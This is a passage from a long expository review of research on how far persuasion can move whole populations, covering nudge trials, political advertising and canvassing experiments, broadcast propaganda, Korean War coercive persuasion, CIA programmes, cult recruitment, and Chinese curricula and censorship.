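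Low power makes published results too high on average when it is combined with *publication bias*, but not by itself. Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to write up, and journals to accept, mainly statistically significant results. Suppose a letter truly raises a response from 26% to 27.4%, and many teams each test it on 484 people, with a control group of the same size. Chance will typically push the measured lift about 3 points up or down, so a trial finds a significant increase only if it measures a lift of roughly 5.5 points or more, which about one trial in 14 will do. If the teams publish only those trials, the average published lift will be nearly 7 points, about five times the true lift. With 10,000 people in each group, the same selection would give an average of about 1.8 points.

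DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as those with one. Correcting for this lowers the academic average from 8.7 points to 3.9, though with a wide margin of error. This selective publication explains 60% to 70% of the gap between the academic and government results. Most of the rest reflects differences in the nudges. Academics more often dealt with people face to face or redesigned the choice, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

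The 1.4-point figure may not be exact either. Every trial is on record, so none could be left out, but the units could still have reported the more flattering results within a trial. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found statistical signs that nudges that backfired were under-represented, though they call this evidence only suggestive. DellaVigna and Linos think 1.4 points is more likely to understate than overstate what behavioural science can do, partly because an agency that tests several versions can keep the best one.

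### Is there an average effect of nudging?

A larger dispute began in 2022, when Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues published *The effectiveness of nudging*, a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies and over 440 effects. It estimated the average effect at 0.43 SD, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 67%.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. When they combined several models of how small and unsuccessful studies go missing, the average effect fell to 0.04 SD, which would raise a share of 50% to less than 52%. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages from −0.01 to 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated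 meta-analytic means*, plotted the effects and found that they broke off sharply near zero in most areas of research, as would happen if researchers had not published results that went the wrong way.

In the main analysis by Maier and colleagues, "no evidence" meant that the data were about equally compatible with no average effect and with some effect, which does not prove that nudges do nothing. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. For nudges that only supply information, the corrected average was zero, with strong evidence against an effect. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it was 0.12 and the evidence was inconclusive. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their scepticism.

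Other critics object to taking an average at all. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson looked up the studies behind the 8.7 points, starting with the largest effects. The three largest came from a Swedish supermarket where someone dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands appeared to raise the bananas' share of sales from 25% to 76%. But the 25% came from the previous week's sales, not a randomised control group. When DellaVigna and Linos dropped this and other problematic studies, the academic average fell from 8.7 points to 6.4.

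The bananas belong to a group of "environmental" nudges that also includes "no junk mail" stickers for letterboxes and a fee to offset the carbon from economists' flights to a conference. Even if every study were sound and the average were corrected for publication bias, an average over such different nudges wouldn't predict what any one of them would do somewhere else.

A *megastudy* avoids part of this problem by testing many interventions at once on the same population, with the same measure of success. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The best programme gave members a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout, and it raised weekly visits by 27%. That is probably an overestimate, because the best of 54 results is likely to have benefited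 from luck. Only 45% of the programmes had a reliable effect, and only 8% had one that researchers could still detect after the four weeks. Outside judges could not predict which programmes would work best.

The winning programme also resembled a payment, since it rewarded people for the behaviour itself. Everyone in a programme got the same reward scheme, whereas algorithms can arrange rewards to steer each person separately.

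### Why effects shrink at scale

Some effects appear to shrink only because the first estimates were too high, while others really do get smaller when an intervention is scaled up. A supermarket can station an assistant near the bananas for a few days, but a government trying to reach millions of people will usually send an email and may have to drop any version that officials consider unacceptable.

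People also respond to a policy in ways that a short trial can't detect. New employees without automatic enrolment eventually sign up, so the wide first-year gap between them and automatically enrolled employees narrows. Potential kidney donors hear that everyone is now presumed willing to donate and conclude that they aren't needed. DellaVigna and Linos did not measure these reactions, so the drop from 8.7 points to 1.4 doesn't include them.

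### Where defaults reach most people

| Choice | Level under opt-in | Level under opt-out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being on record as an organ donor, European averages | 15% | 98% | 83 |
| Joining a company pension, recent hires | 37% | 86% | 48 |
| Being an organ donor, imagined move to a new state | 42% | 82% | 40 |
| Paying a carbon fee for a conference flight | 39% | 44% | 5 |

The first row compares countries, so it is weaker evidence than the other rows that the default caused the gap. Even so, the order makes sense. Donor status costs nothing during life, many people have never thought about it, and changing it takes paperwork. The economists booking a conference faced an immediate charge and were already making decisions about their trip, so the default changed few of their choices. The automatic increases in pension contributions also affected people's pay at once, and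 in the plans that Choi and colleagues studied, most employees avoided the first increase.

People can stick with a default that becomes more expensive if opting out also becomes more expensive. In the United Kingdom, the minimum pension contribution rose from 2% to 8% of income without a significant rise in opt-outs, but the employer contribution that employees would lose by opting out rose from 1% to 3% over the same period.

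What people already want also limits a default's reach. *Emotion Beyond Bias* concludes from earlier research that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, and that knowing about the nudge makes no difference. Defaults therefore get the highest uptake where people care little about the outcome and opting out is possible but tedious. That uptake lasts only as long as nobody has to act. For example, a default can put nearly everyone on a donor register, but the donation may still depend on a family's answer at the hospital.

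## Campaigns, advertising and propaganda aimed at whole populations

A party, company or government with a message for millions of people must first get them to notice it, whereas an employer can put a default in front of every new recruit. People must then accept the message, remember it and act on it. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire described persuasion as a series of stages like these, with some people dropping out at each.

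A campaign loses people at each step from reaching them to getting them to act, and these losses multiply. Suppose a campaign aims a message at a million people who would not otherwise respond. It reaches 60% of them, and half of those pay attention. Of those who pay attention, 5% accept the message, 40% of those still agree with it when it is time to act, and half of those act. That leaves 3,000 people, or 0.3%. Reaching all million would raise the total only to 5,000, while raising acceptance from 5% to 25% would raise it to 15,000. A campaign that already has a large audience therefore gains little by reaching more people.

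Even this estimate may be too high, because it treats the stages as independent. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to notice a political message, and many of them have already made up their minds.

### One more advertisement

Researchers can avoid most of the loss at the first two stages by showing people the message directly. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 political advertisements this way during the 2016 American presidential race, in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, a representative online sample watched either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. More than nine in ten of those assigned to see a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one.

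On average, an advertisement moved opinion of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People answered the survey right after viewing the advertisement, so they had little time to forget it.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average hid large effects that cancelled out, as could happen if an advertisement won over independents and repelled partisans. Independents moved no more than partisans, and attacks worked about as well as praise. They estimate that the true effect on voting varied between advertisements with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so few advertisements would move more than 5% of viewers. As they point out, if journals had published only the statistically significant effects on favourability, readers would have seen four experiments, including one big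 success and one big failure, and might have invented theories to explain the difference.

Advertisements that people see in ordinary life are no more effective. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised trial of online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the targeted precincts. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied television advertising for 288 consumer brands. Their estimates imply that a typical brand would sell only about 1% more if it doubled its advertising.

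### Campaigning close to an election

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American campaigns. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800. They thought the evidence could support at most one in 175.

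The earlier experiments on personal contact were imprecise, so the researchers ran nine more studies, seven of them randomised, with the canvassing organisation Working America. In the randomised experiments, canvassers gave some voters a persuasive talk and others an unrelated one, and the researchers compared only people who answered the door. Across the old and new studies combined, personal contact in the last two months of the campaign raised support for a candidate by an estimated 0.58 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.50 to 1.66.

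Poor canvassing does not explain this result. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. In North Carolina in 2016, it raised turnout by nearly 2 points, even though it could not change whom people voted for. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out does not explain the result either, because an opponent could not aim its reply only at the voters the researchers had picked at random.

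Kalla and Broockman use party loyalty to explain why canvassing has more effect in primaries than in general elections. In a general election, most voters already agree with their party on the issues, and by the last weeks they have learned everything they are willing to take in from the news. In a primary, all the candidates belong to one party, so voters can't rely on the party label and a canvasser has more to add.

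Their account also predicts that persuasion should work for a while if it comes early, before voters have heard from both sides. They found four campaigns where they could test this.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once (points) | Same contact, measured later (points) | Late contact (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
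| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically reliable. The television effect vanished within a week. A campaign that tests its advertisements in the spring and measures their effect immediately will therefore expect many more votes from them than it will get.

Some voters do seem to stay persuadable. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to learn which kinds of voter responded to canvassing, then canvassed similar people. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. However, the follow-up studies were not randomised, and Kalla and Broockman accept that the result may be a fluke.

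All these experiments measure the effect of one extra contact while everyone remains exposed to the rest of the campaign. They can't show what would happen if a candidate changed position on an important issue or stopped campaigning altogether.

### Longer conversations at the door

The same two researchers had earlier found a much larger and more lasting effect from a different kind of canvassing. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, studied conversations of about ten minutes in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. Volunteers and staff from two gay and transgender rights organisations asked residents for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each resident to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might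 feel the same. Canvassers talked to the control group about recycling.

The conversations raised people's warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. By comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect of the conversations was still present three months later.

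The evidence on the new law is weaker. At first the two groups supported it equally. The researchers suspected that many people did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the survey. After that, people who had taken part in the conversation were 0.36 points more supportive than the other group on a seven-point scale. An attack advertisement lowered support in both groups, but the gap between them remained. These differences are only just statistically significant.

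The study also tested whether the method worked at all, because the journal *Science* had retracted an earlier article on similar canvassing about same-sex marriage after doubts about whether its data were genuine. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported further experiments, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Conversations using arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them, hostility fell for at least four months, but only by about 0.08 standard deviations.

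Such conversations are hard to have with a whole population. The researchers invited 68,378 Miami voters to take a survey, 1,825 did, and 501 of those later came to the door. People who answer surveys may also be more willing than most to talk to a stranger. Ten-minute conversations with a million people would take about 167,000 hours, not counting time spent walking between houses or waiting at unanswered doors.

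### How a cable channel or a hill can serve as an experiment

Broadcasters can reach a million people at once, but researchers can rarely decide at random who watches or listens. Comparing a channel's viewers with everyone else mostly shows what kind of people choose to watch it. Economists therefore look for a *natural experiment*, in which some accident brings a broadcast to one place but not to a similar one.

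*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used the spread of Fox News, which started in October 1996. Local cable companies had limited room for channels and signed agreements with Fox at different times. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband carried the channel in 32.5% of its towns and Adelphia in 7.5%. Neighbouring towns often differed in whether they got Fox News simply because different companies served them.

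The two economists compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that, between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had become available. After controlling for geography and the local cable system, they found that those towns had not already been moving towards the Republicans. An earlier draft of the paper had found no effect, but Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found an effect of about the same size using new data. They also estimate that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative.

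How persuasive this makes Fox News depends on who counts as a viewer. About 17% of people said they had watched it in the previous week, but in a sample that kept diaries, only 3.5% had watched for a full half-hour. Dividing the same votes by the larger audience gives a persuasion rate of 3% to 8%, and dividing them by the smaller one gives 11% to 28%. Some of the new Republican votes came from higher turnout rather than from people switching sides. Turnout rose particularly in Democratic districts, where DellaVigna and Kaplan think the channel brought out conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home.

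Studies of radio often rely on chance differences in reception caused by the landscape. A hill between a village and a transmitter can block the signal, while a village at the same distance across a plain receives it clearly. Researchers calculate signal strength in each place from the terrain and the transmitter's position and power, then compare places that are similar except for reception. The method fails if the terrain affects the outcome in some other way, for example if villages behind hills are also poorer or harder for a militia to reach. Researchers try to adjust for such differences, but they can't rule all of them out.

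### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses differences in signal strength to estimate how radio affected support for the Nazis. From the late 1920s, the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured it, and Nazi support grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and his party took over the broadcasts. By the election that March, the last with real competition, radio was helping the Nazis.

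Under the Nazi dictatorship, radio propaganda helped recruit party members and led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But its effect depended on what listeners already believed. It was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, and it reduced hostile acts against Jews where antisemitism had historically been weak. Three of the same economists found a similar reaction in Croatia, where villages that could pick up Serbian public radio voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists, although the programmes were not aimed at Croatians.

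Listeners learn from a broadcast what the speaker wants as well as what the speaker claims. Sympathetic listeners may take this as encouragement or a sign that others agree with them, while those who distrust the speaker may take it as a warning. The two reactions can cancel out in a national average. Coppock and colleagues looked for such opposite reactions among American partisans and found little evidence of them. However, they tested ordinary campaign advertisements, and a call for persecution may divide its audience far more.

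In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to take part in the genocide of the Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and used later prosecutions to measure how many people had taken part. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the broadcasts, or roughly 10% of all perpetrators. He estimated that most of the effect on militia violence was indirect, because the broadcasts also raised participation in neighbouring villages.

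The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical view in 2007, partly from interviews with convicted perpetrators. Few of them named radio as their reason for taking part, and face-to-face recruitment by other men seemed to matter more. The two accounts are partly compatible. If a broadcast moved a few local leaders, who then pressed their neighbours to join, most of those neighbours would truthfully say that the radio had not persuaded them. In both accounts, most of the killing had causes other than RTLM, including the army and local officials who organised it. People in all these countries still had some access to other views, unlike people in a state that also controls schools and censors every rival source.

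### Facebook and the Russian accounts

Social media companies can run randomized experiments on a scale that broadcasters cannot. On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues at Facebook and the University of California, San Diego, randomly divided 61 million adult users into three groups. Nearly all of them saw a reminder to vote, with a button to report having voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 saw the same reminder without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message.

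The researchers checked public records for 6.3 million users. Those who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than those who saw no message. The reminder without pictures had no detectable effect. As with the Michigan letter about neighbours' voting records, the effect came from the social part of the message, though showing people pictures of their friends puts much less pressure on them than threatening to tell their neighbours whether they voted. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes. They attributed most of these to its indirect effect on the friends of people who received it, separate from any effect of seeing it themselves.

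The Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election had a large potential audience too, but exposure was very uneven. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans to surveys taken before and after exposure. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to posts from the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. Users saw far more posts from American politicians and news organisations than from the Russian accounts.

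Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. But the study did not assign exposure at random, and a survey of this size could miss an effect of a fraction of a point. It also leaves out Facebook and the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. Still, most of the posts went to a small group who already leaned towards the candidate the accounts favoured, which by itself limits the effect the accounts could have had.

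### Why one point can matter

One percentage point of an electorate of 150 million is 1.5 million people. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by two points, because one candidate loses every vote the other gains. Outside elections, the average government nudge raises the share of people who do what the agency wants by 1.4 points, which would be about 322,000 more people in a population of 23 million.

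The 2000 presidential election came down to Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of nearly six million. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide, and conclude that it probably decided the result. Even a campaign that converted only one in 800 of the people it contacted could have changed the outcome. Bush's opponent needed 269 Bush voters to switch, which would have taken about 215,000 contacts at that rate.

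Few elections are that close, and campaigners don't know beforehand which ones will be. They also can't multiply the effect of one advertisement by the number they buy, because nobody knows how quickly the effect shrinks with repetition. Coppock and colleagues found similar effects in battleground states, where people had already seen many advertisements, and in other states, which suggests that the effect may not shrink quickly. But the opposing side usually advertises as well, so the net effect depends on how much more of the audience's attention one side can get than the other.

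## Control of a person's whole environment

A captor can shut out most of the opponents, friends and other influences that an advertiser has to compete with. The captor can also decide what prisoners read, whom they live with and what happens to them if they refuse to cooperate. No ethics committee would approve an experiment on this kind of control, so the best evidence comes from people who lived under it, especially the Westerners whom Chinese Communists held in the early 1950s.

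Americans called what happened to these prisoners "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter took from a Chinese phrase. Hunter claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists could manipulate minds by combining modern technology with Ivan Pavlov's theory of conditioned reflexes. According to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of the brainwashing scare, the word might never have caught on without the Korean War. In 1952 Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other captured American airmen publicly confessed to germ warfare, and after the armistice 21 American prisoners refused to go home.

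In *Brainwashing* (1960), the psychologist Edgar Schein preferred the term "coercive persuasion". In his account, captors use force to keep a person in a setting where other people can persuade him. He thought the methods were neither new nor irresistible, and he doubted that they owed much to Pavlov.

### American prisoners in Korea

The Chinese captured most of their American prisoners during the first winter of the Korean War. Schein reports that the prisoners were cold and poorly fed, that their illnesses went untreated, and that more than 40% of them died within six months. The survivors therefore knew that they could die if they lost their captors' favour.

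Conditions improved in the permanent camps, where the Chinese set about breaking up the prisoners' groups. They separated the officers and then the sergeants from the other men, and put low-ranking or cooperative prisoners in charge of squads. They removed any new leader who emerged and banned religious services and sports they had not organised. Informers reported private conversations, and the guards let the prisoners know it. Prisoners received only mail that was harmless or contained bad news, and if they asked about other letters, the guards usually said none had come. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people released from Chinese prisons, later called such control of all communication "milieu control".

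Prisoners who cooperated got extra food, cigarettes and freedom of movement, while those who resisted lost food and medicine. The first steps were small. According to Global Dashboard, a prisoner might admit that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, then share the list in a discussion group or on the radio. This resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, except that the person asking also controlled the prisoner's food.

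The number of men who gave in depends on what counts as giving in. Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, cite one count in which 15% of American army prisoners cooperated "unduly". They add that if every man had a duty to resist actively throughout his captivity, 95% fell short. Schein found estimates of collaboration ranging from 10% to 70%. An Air Force surgeon used the upper figure to tell a civic club in 1957 that about 70% had become traitors, according to the newspaper report *Brainwashing in Korea*. But the broadest counts could include a man who put a line about peace in a letter because the camp would not otherwise send it.

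| Response | Share of American prisoners |
|---|---|
| Fell short of the strictest standard of resistance | 95% |
| Collaborated at least once, highest estimate | 70% |
| Cooperated "unduly" | 15% |
| Collaborated at least once, lowest estimate | 10% |
| Refused to go home | 0.5% of survivors |

The last row uses figures from the Korean War Educator, a history website, which lists 4,418 Americans who returned and 21 who refused to. Farber and colleagues doubt that all 21 were true converts. Schein says there was virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners. He calls the indoctrination a dramatic failure, though he thinks the Chinese must have been pleased with the propaganda they got.

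Farber and colleagues explain how captors could get so much compliance with so little change of belief. Hunger, illness and exhaustion weakened the prisoners, who lived in constant fear and depended on their captors for any relief. The captors occasionally eased these conditions, which kept hope alive, and they could do so just after a prisoner had said what they wanted. He learned which words brought relief, and he did not have to believe them. Wanting company made prisoners more susceptible, because even an interrogation was a conversation. Lifton noticed that many of the men who resisted most aggressively had antisocial tendencies.

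The airmen who confessed to germ warfare endured harsher treatment, often in prolonged isolation. Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions* (1957) sorts the methods used on them into eight types and describes the purpose of those methods as compliance. According to Qu, in *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, many other American prisoners resisted indoctrination by rallying around the Ku Klux Klan.

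### The group cell in Peking

The Chinese came closer to changing beliefs at a prison in Peking. They had arrested several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and other professionals, and they held some of them there. Schein describes two phases at the prison, which he calls unfreezing and changing.

The authorities put a new prisoner in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and thought it their duty to help him confess. He did not know what to confess to. His cellmates shouted at him, sometimes beat him, and rejected any description he gave of himself except "criminal". They treated small failings as proof of his bad character. If he took up too much room while asleep, they saw it as evidence of bourgeois selfishness. If the guards had chained his hands behind his back, he depended on his cellmates to feed him. The pressure went on day and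 night for weeks or months.

The change began when the prisoner saw that his cellmates were sincere. He felt guilty about his hostility to them and tried to understand how they saw him. The authorities wanted him to accept that what he had really done was criminal from "the people's standpoint", not to invent a crime. A letter home about a trip through farmland, for example, could have given the Americans economic intelligence. Once he began to reason this way, the abuse gave way to encouragement and friendship.

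About a quarter of the participants in Asch's experiments never went along with the group, so Schein overstates the result when he cites it to argue that a unanimous group is virtually impossible to resist. However, Asch's participants were students who faced a group of actors for only one session, so their resistance may not show how well people would resist a group they couldn't leave.

Even so, Schein guesses that no more than about 50 Westerners went through the full process. Most of the others were in less efficient prisons, sat through study sessions as a daily ritual, or shared cells with equally unreformed prisoners. Some signed confessions and retracted them as soon as they were free. He concludes that real change required both a highly effective group cell and a prisoner already disposed to change.

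### What the CIA looked for

The American Central Intelligence Agency had begun its own search before the Korean War. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents, the agency's director approved Project BLUEBIRD in April 1950. Its teams were to question defectors and agents using lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis. The Intercept (2026) reports that Korean prisoners of war were among the unwitting subjects of the agency's early tests.

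The later projects ARTICHOKE and MKULTRA were more ambitious. CIA chemists listed the substances they hoped to develop, including some that would cause amnesia, promote illogical thinking or alter the structure of a personality. Researchers gave LSD to prisoners and hospital patients, and a narcotics agent slipped it to people who didn't know they were being tested.

A 1952 CIA memo called drugs and hypnosis "entirely successful" in interrogations of suspected Russian double agents. In 1963, after ten years of MKULTRA, the agency's inspector general found that as of 1960 there was no effective truth serum or "recruitment pill", though there had been real progress in using drugs to support interrogation. His assessment deserves more weight than the memo because he was not judging his own operation. Nobody can fully check either account, because the agency's director had seven boxes of research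 files destroyed in 1973 (National Security Archive, 2026).

In the most extreme attempt to rebuild a mind, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron subjected patients at a Montreal hospital to drugs, electroshock and induced sleep for weeks or months. The CIA helped pay for this work, but Torbay (2023) argues in *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron* that Cameron started it before the agency contacted him and probably never knew where the money came from. The surviving records of these programmes describe terrible injuries, but no reliable way to give a person a chosen belief or loyalty.

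John Gittinger, a psychologist who spent 26 years at the CIA, told senators in 1977 that by the early 1960s he had become satisfied that brainwashing was largely a matter of isolating someone and keeping him under long stress and interrogation, and did not depend on drugs or any other exotic device (transcript in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, *Testimony of Philip Goldman, Former Employee, Central Intelligence Agency*). He added that captors could produce "any change" that way. That claim goes well beyond what happened in Korea.

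### A religious group that guests could leave

In the 1970s, critics of new religious movements argued that these groups used the same techniques on young people in the West. The psychologist Margaret Singer was a leading advocate of this view, according to *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*. Much of the argument concerned the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies after its founder, Sun Myung Moon.

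The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church from the inside. It took her about two years to start because the movement did not normally admit researchers (Barker, 2011). She surveyed 224 British members, 217 people at workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one, according to the database British Religion in Numbers. A review in The Spectator (1984) gives the main result of her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984): of people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Another account of the same research gives 8% instead of 10%.

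In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed guests through a 21-day series of workshops and found a similar pattern.

| Stage | Barker | Galanter |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the two-day workshop | 100% | 100% |
| Chose to continue | not given | 29% |
| Joined | 10% (for more than a week) | 9% |
| Full-time member two years later | 4% | not given |

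Both columns start with people who had already agreed to come for a weekend. The numbers would be far lower as a share of everyone members approached in the street.

Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* disputes the claim that recruits did not join by choice. According to that claim, the groups trapped them with psychological techniques that Communists had developed in the Soviet purge trials and the Chinese camps. Some of what happened at workshops does resemble the camps. Hosts never left guests alone and showered them with attention. One visitor who tried to leave a week-long workshop in New York State recalled that members promised to call a taxi but didn't, and that his backpack then disappeared until he threatened to sue.

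Critics also point out that 4% is a high success rate for one weekend. By their estimate, only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward to commit themselves, and those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the church running the weekend asked recruits to commit their whole lives. A low success rate also doesn't prove that the few who joined did so freely, since a technique might overwhelm one person in 25 and leave the others unaffected.

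More than half of those who joined for over a week were no longer full-time members two years later, so the church's technique was not irresistible. In Galanter's comparison of the guests, those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late, but they believed its teachings no more strongly and felt no closer to the group. This suggests that the church recruited most successfully among people who had little to go back to, which is a reason to worry about how it treated lonely guests, even if they could leave.

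### Public conformity and private belief

A government can use some of the methods used on prisoners in ordinary life, even though it cannot imprison a whole population. After 1949 the Chinese Communists organised study groups of 10 to 12 people in villages, schools, factories and farms. Schein describes how members wrote autobiographies, criticised themselves and each other, and argued with anyone who doubted the official line until everyone agreed. Each citizen also had to report on several others. Visitors were struck by how alike everybody looked, spoke and acted.

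One reason to distrust that impression is what the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification*, which is publicly expressing a preference one doesn't privately hold because of how other people will react. Suppose that 30% of a population sincerely support a government and that 80% of the rest pretend to. Public support is then 30% plus 80% of 70%, or 86%. Outside observers see near-unanimity, and so do the pretenders, who can't tell how many of their neighbours are also pretending. Harsher punishment for dissent makes more people pretend, which raises public support but not sincere support.

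There were some signs of this in China in the 1950s. After Mao invited criticism in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, a burst of criticism followed. Defectors said people took part in the study sessions only superficially, and Westerners released from political prisons reported that many critics held there remained unreformed. Schein still thought the idealistic message had strongly impressed many young people, and that the effects varied with the skill of the local organisers.

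### Textbooks and an uncensored internet

Two more recent experiments come closer to measuring belief. The first is a natural experiment in China, which introduced a new politics curriculum in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, with the stated aim of shaping students' views. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared students who had just missed the new textbooks with slightly younger students from the same province who had used them. Provinces that switched in other years showed how much attitudes were changing independently of the curriculum.

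Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Compared with students who had used the old books, those who had used the new ones viewed China's system of government more favourably, were more sceptical of free markets and had different views on democracy. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. The students had already left school, so the effect outlasted the lessons. But both groups had grown up with the same censored media, so the comparison measures only the difference between two official curricula.

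In the second experiment, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave Beijing university students free software to bypass the state's internet controls and followed them for 18 months. More than half of the students who received only the software activated it, but they spent virtually no time on foreign news sites. Other students also received encouragement, including small payments for answering quizzes about articles in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. This raised activation by 14 percentage points and led many of them to read foreign news.

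The students kept reading after the payments stopped. Lantern, which makes software of this kind, summarises the later results. Students who received four months of encouragement spent 3.4 minutes a week longer on leading foreign news sites than those with access alone. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month for access themselves. Across all the outcomes that Chen and Yang measured, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 56th, according to Lantern. That is a shift of about 0.23 SD if the answers follow a bell curve. The students became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about economic growth, and more of them planned to attend graduate school abroad.

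These results complicate Kuran's account. Secret dissenters should have sought out foreign news once they had free access, but many students had apparently never thought it worth looking for, so part of their conformity was sincere, at least until they read something else. Students also shared little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculate that with such low demand and so little sharing, censorship could survive even if many citizens got uncensored access.

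### The cost per person and what lasts

The deepest changes took by far the most labour. If four cellmates worked on a prisoner for 16 hours a day over six months, they would spend nearly 12,000 hours on him, about 70,000 times as long as one of the ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami. The Chinese state could supply this labour because the cellmates were prisoners too. Outside the prisons, the Communists claimed that during special campaigns they could mobilise 15% of the population to persuade the other 85%, or roughly one propagandist for every six people. The Unification Church had to host about 25 weekend guests for each one who was still a full-time member two years later. Textbooks and censorship took far less labour per person, because pupils have to attend school anyway and most of the students in Chen and Yang's study never tried to read what the state had blocked.

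People generally stopped complying once the threat ended. The main effect Schein found in returning prisoners of war was emotional withdrawal, which in some cases took months to wear off. Of the small group who left China still professing Communist views, several later wondered how they could ever have believed what they had said, and several wavered between the two sides. Schein thought that a new attitude would last only if it fitted a person's other values and people at home supported it.

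Most people in the other studies were still in the setting that supported their new views. The students with the new textbooks still lived under the government that had written them, and Chen and Yang's students could still read foreign news. A few of the Peking prisoners, however, kept their beliefs even in a hostile America, where they still said that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. According to Schein, they had built their new outlook on ethical principles that Communism shares with other value systems.

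## Why the last part of a population is hard to move

Letters and advertisements leave most of their audience unmoved, and even prisoners under almost total control did not all give in. Part of the explanation is arithmetic and would apply even if nobody were especially stubborn. The next four models illustrate this part with invented numbers. The rest of the explanation is psychological, and researchers have measured it.

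### Equal pushes, smaller gains

Suppose everyone in a population has some inclination towards the target response, and gives that response if the inclination is above a certain threshold. Suppose also that most people are near the middle of the range and few are at the extremes. If half the population is below the threshold, a push that raises everyone's inclination equally will carry many people over it. If nearly everyone is already above the threshold, the same push will carry few people over, because few are just below it.

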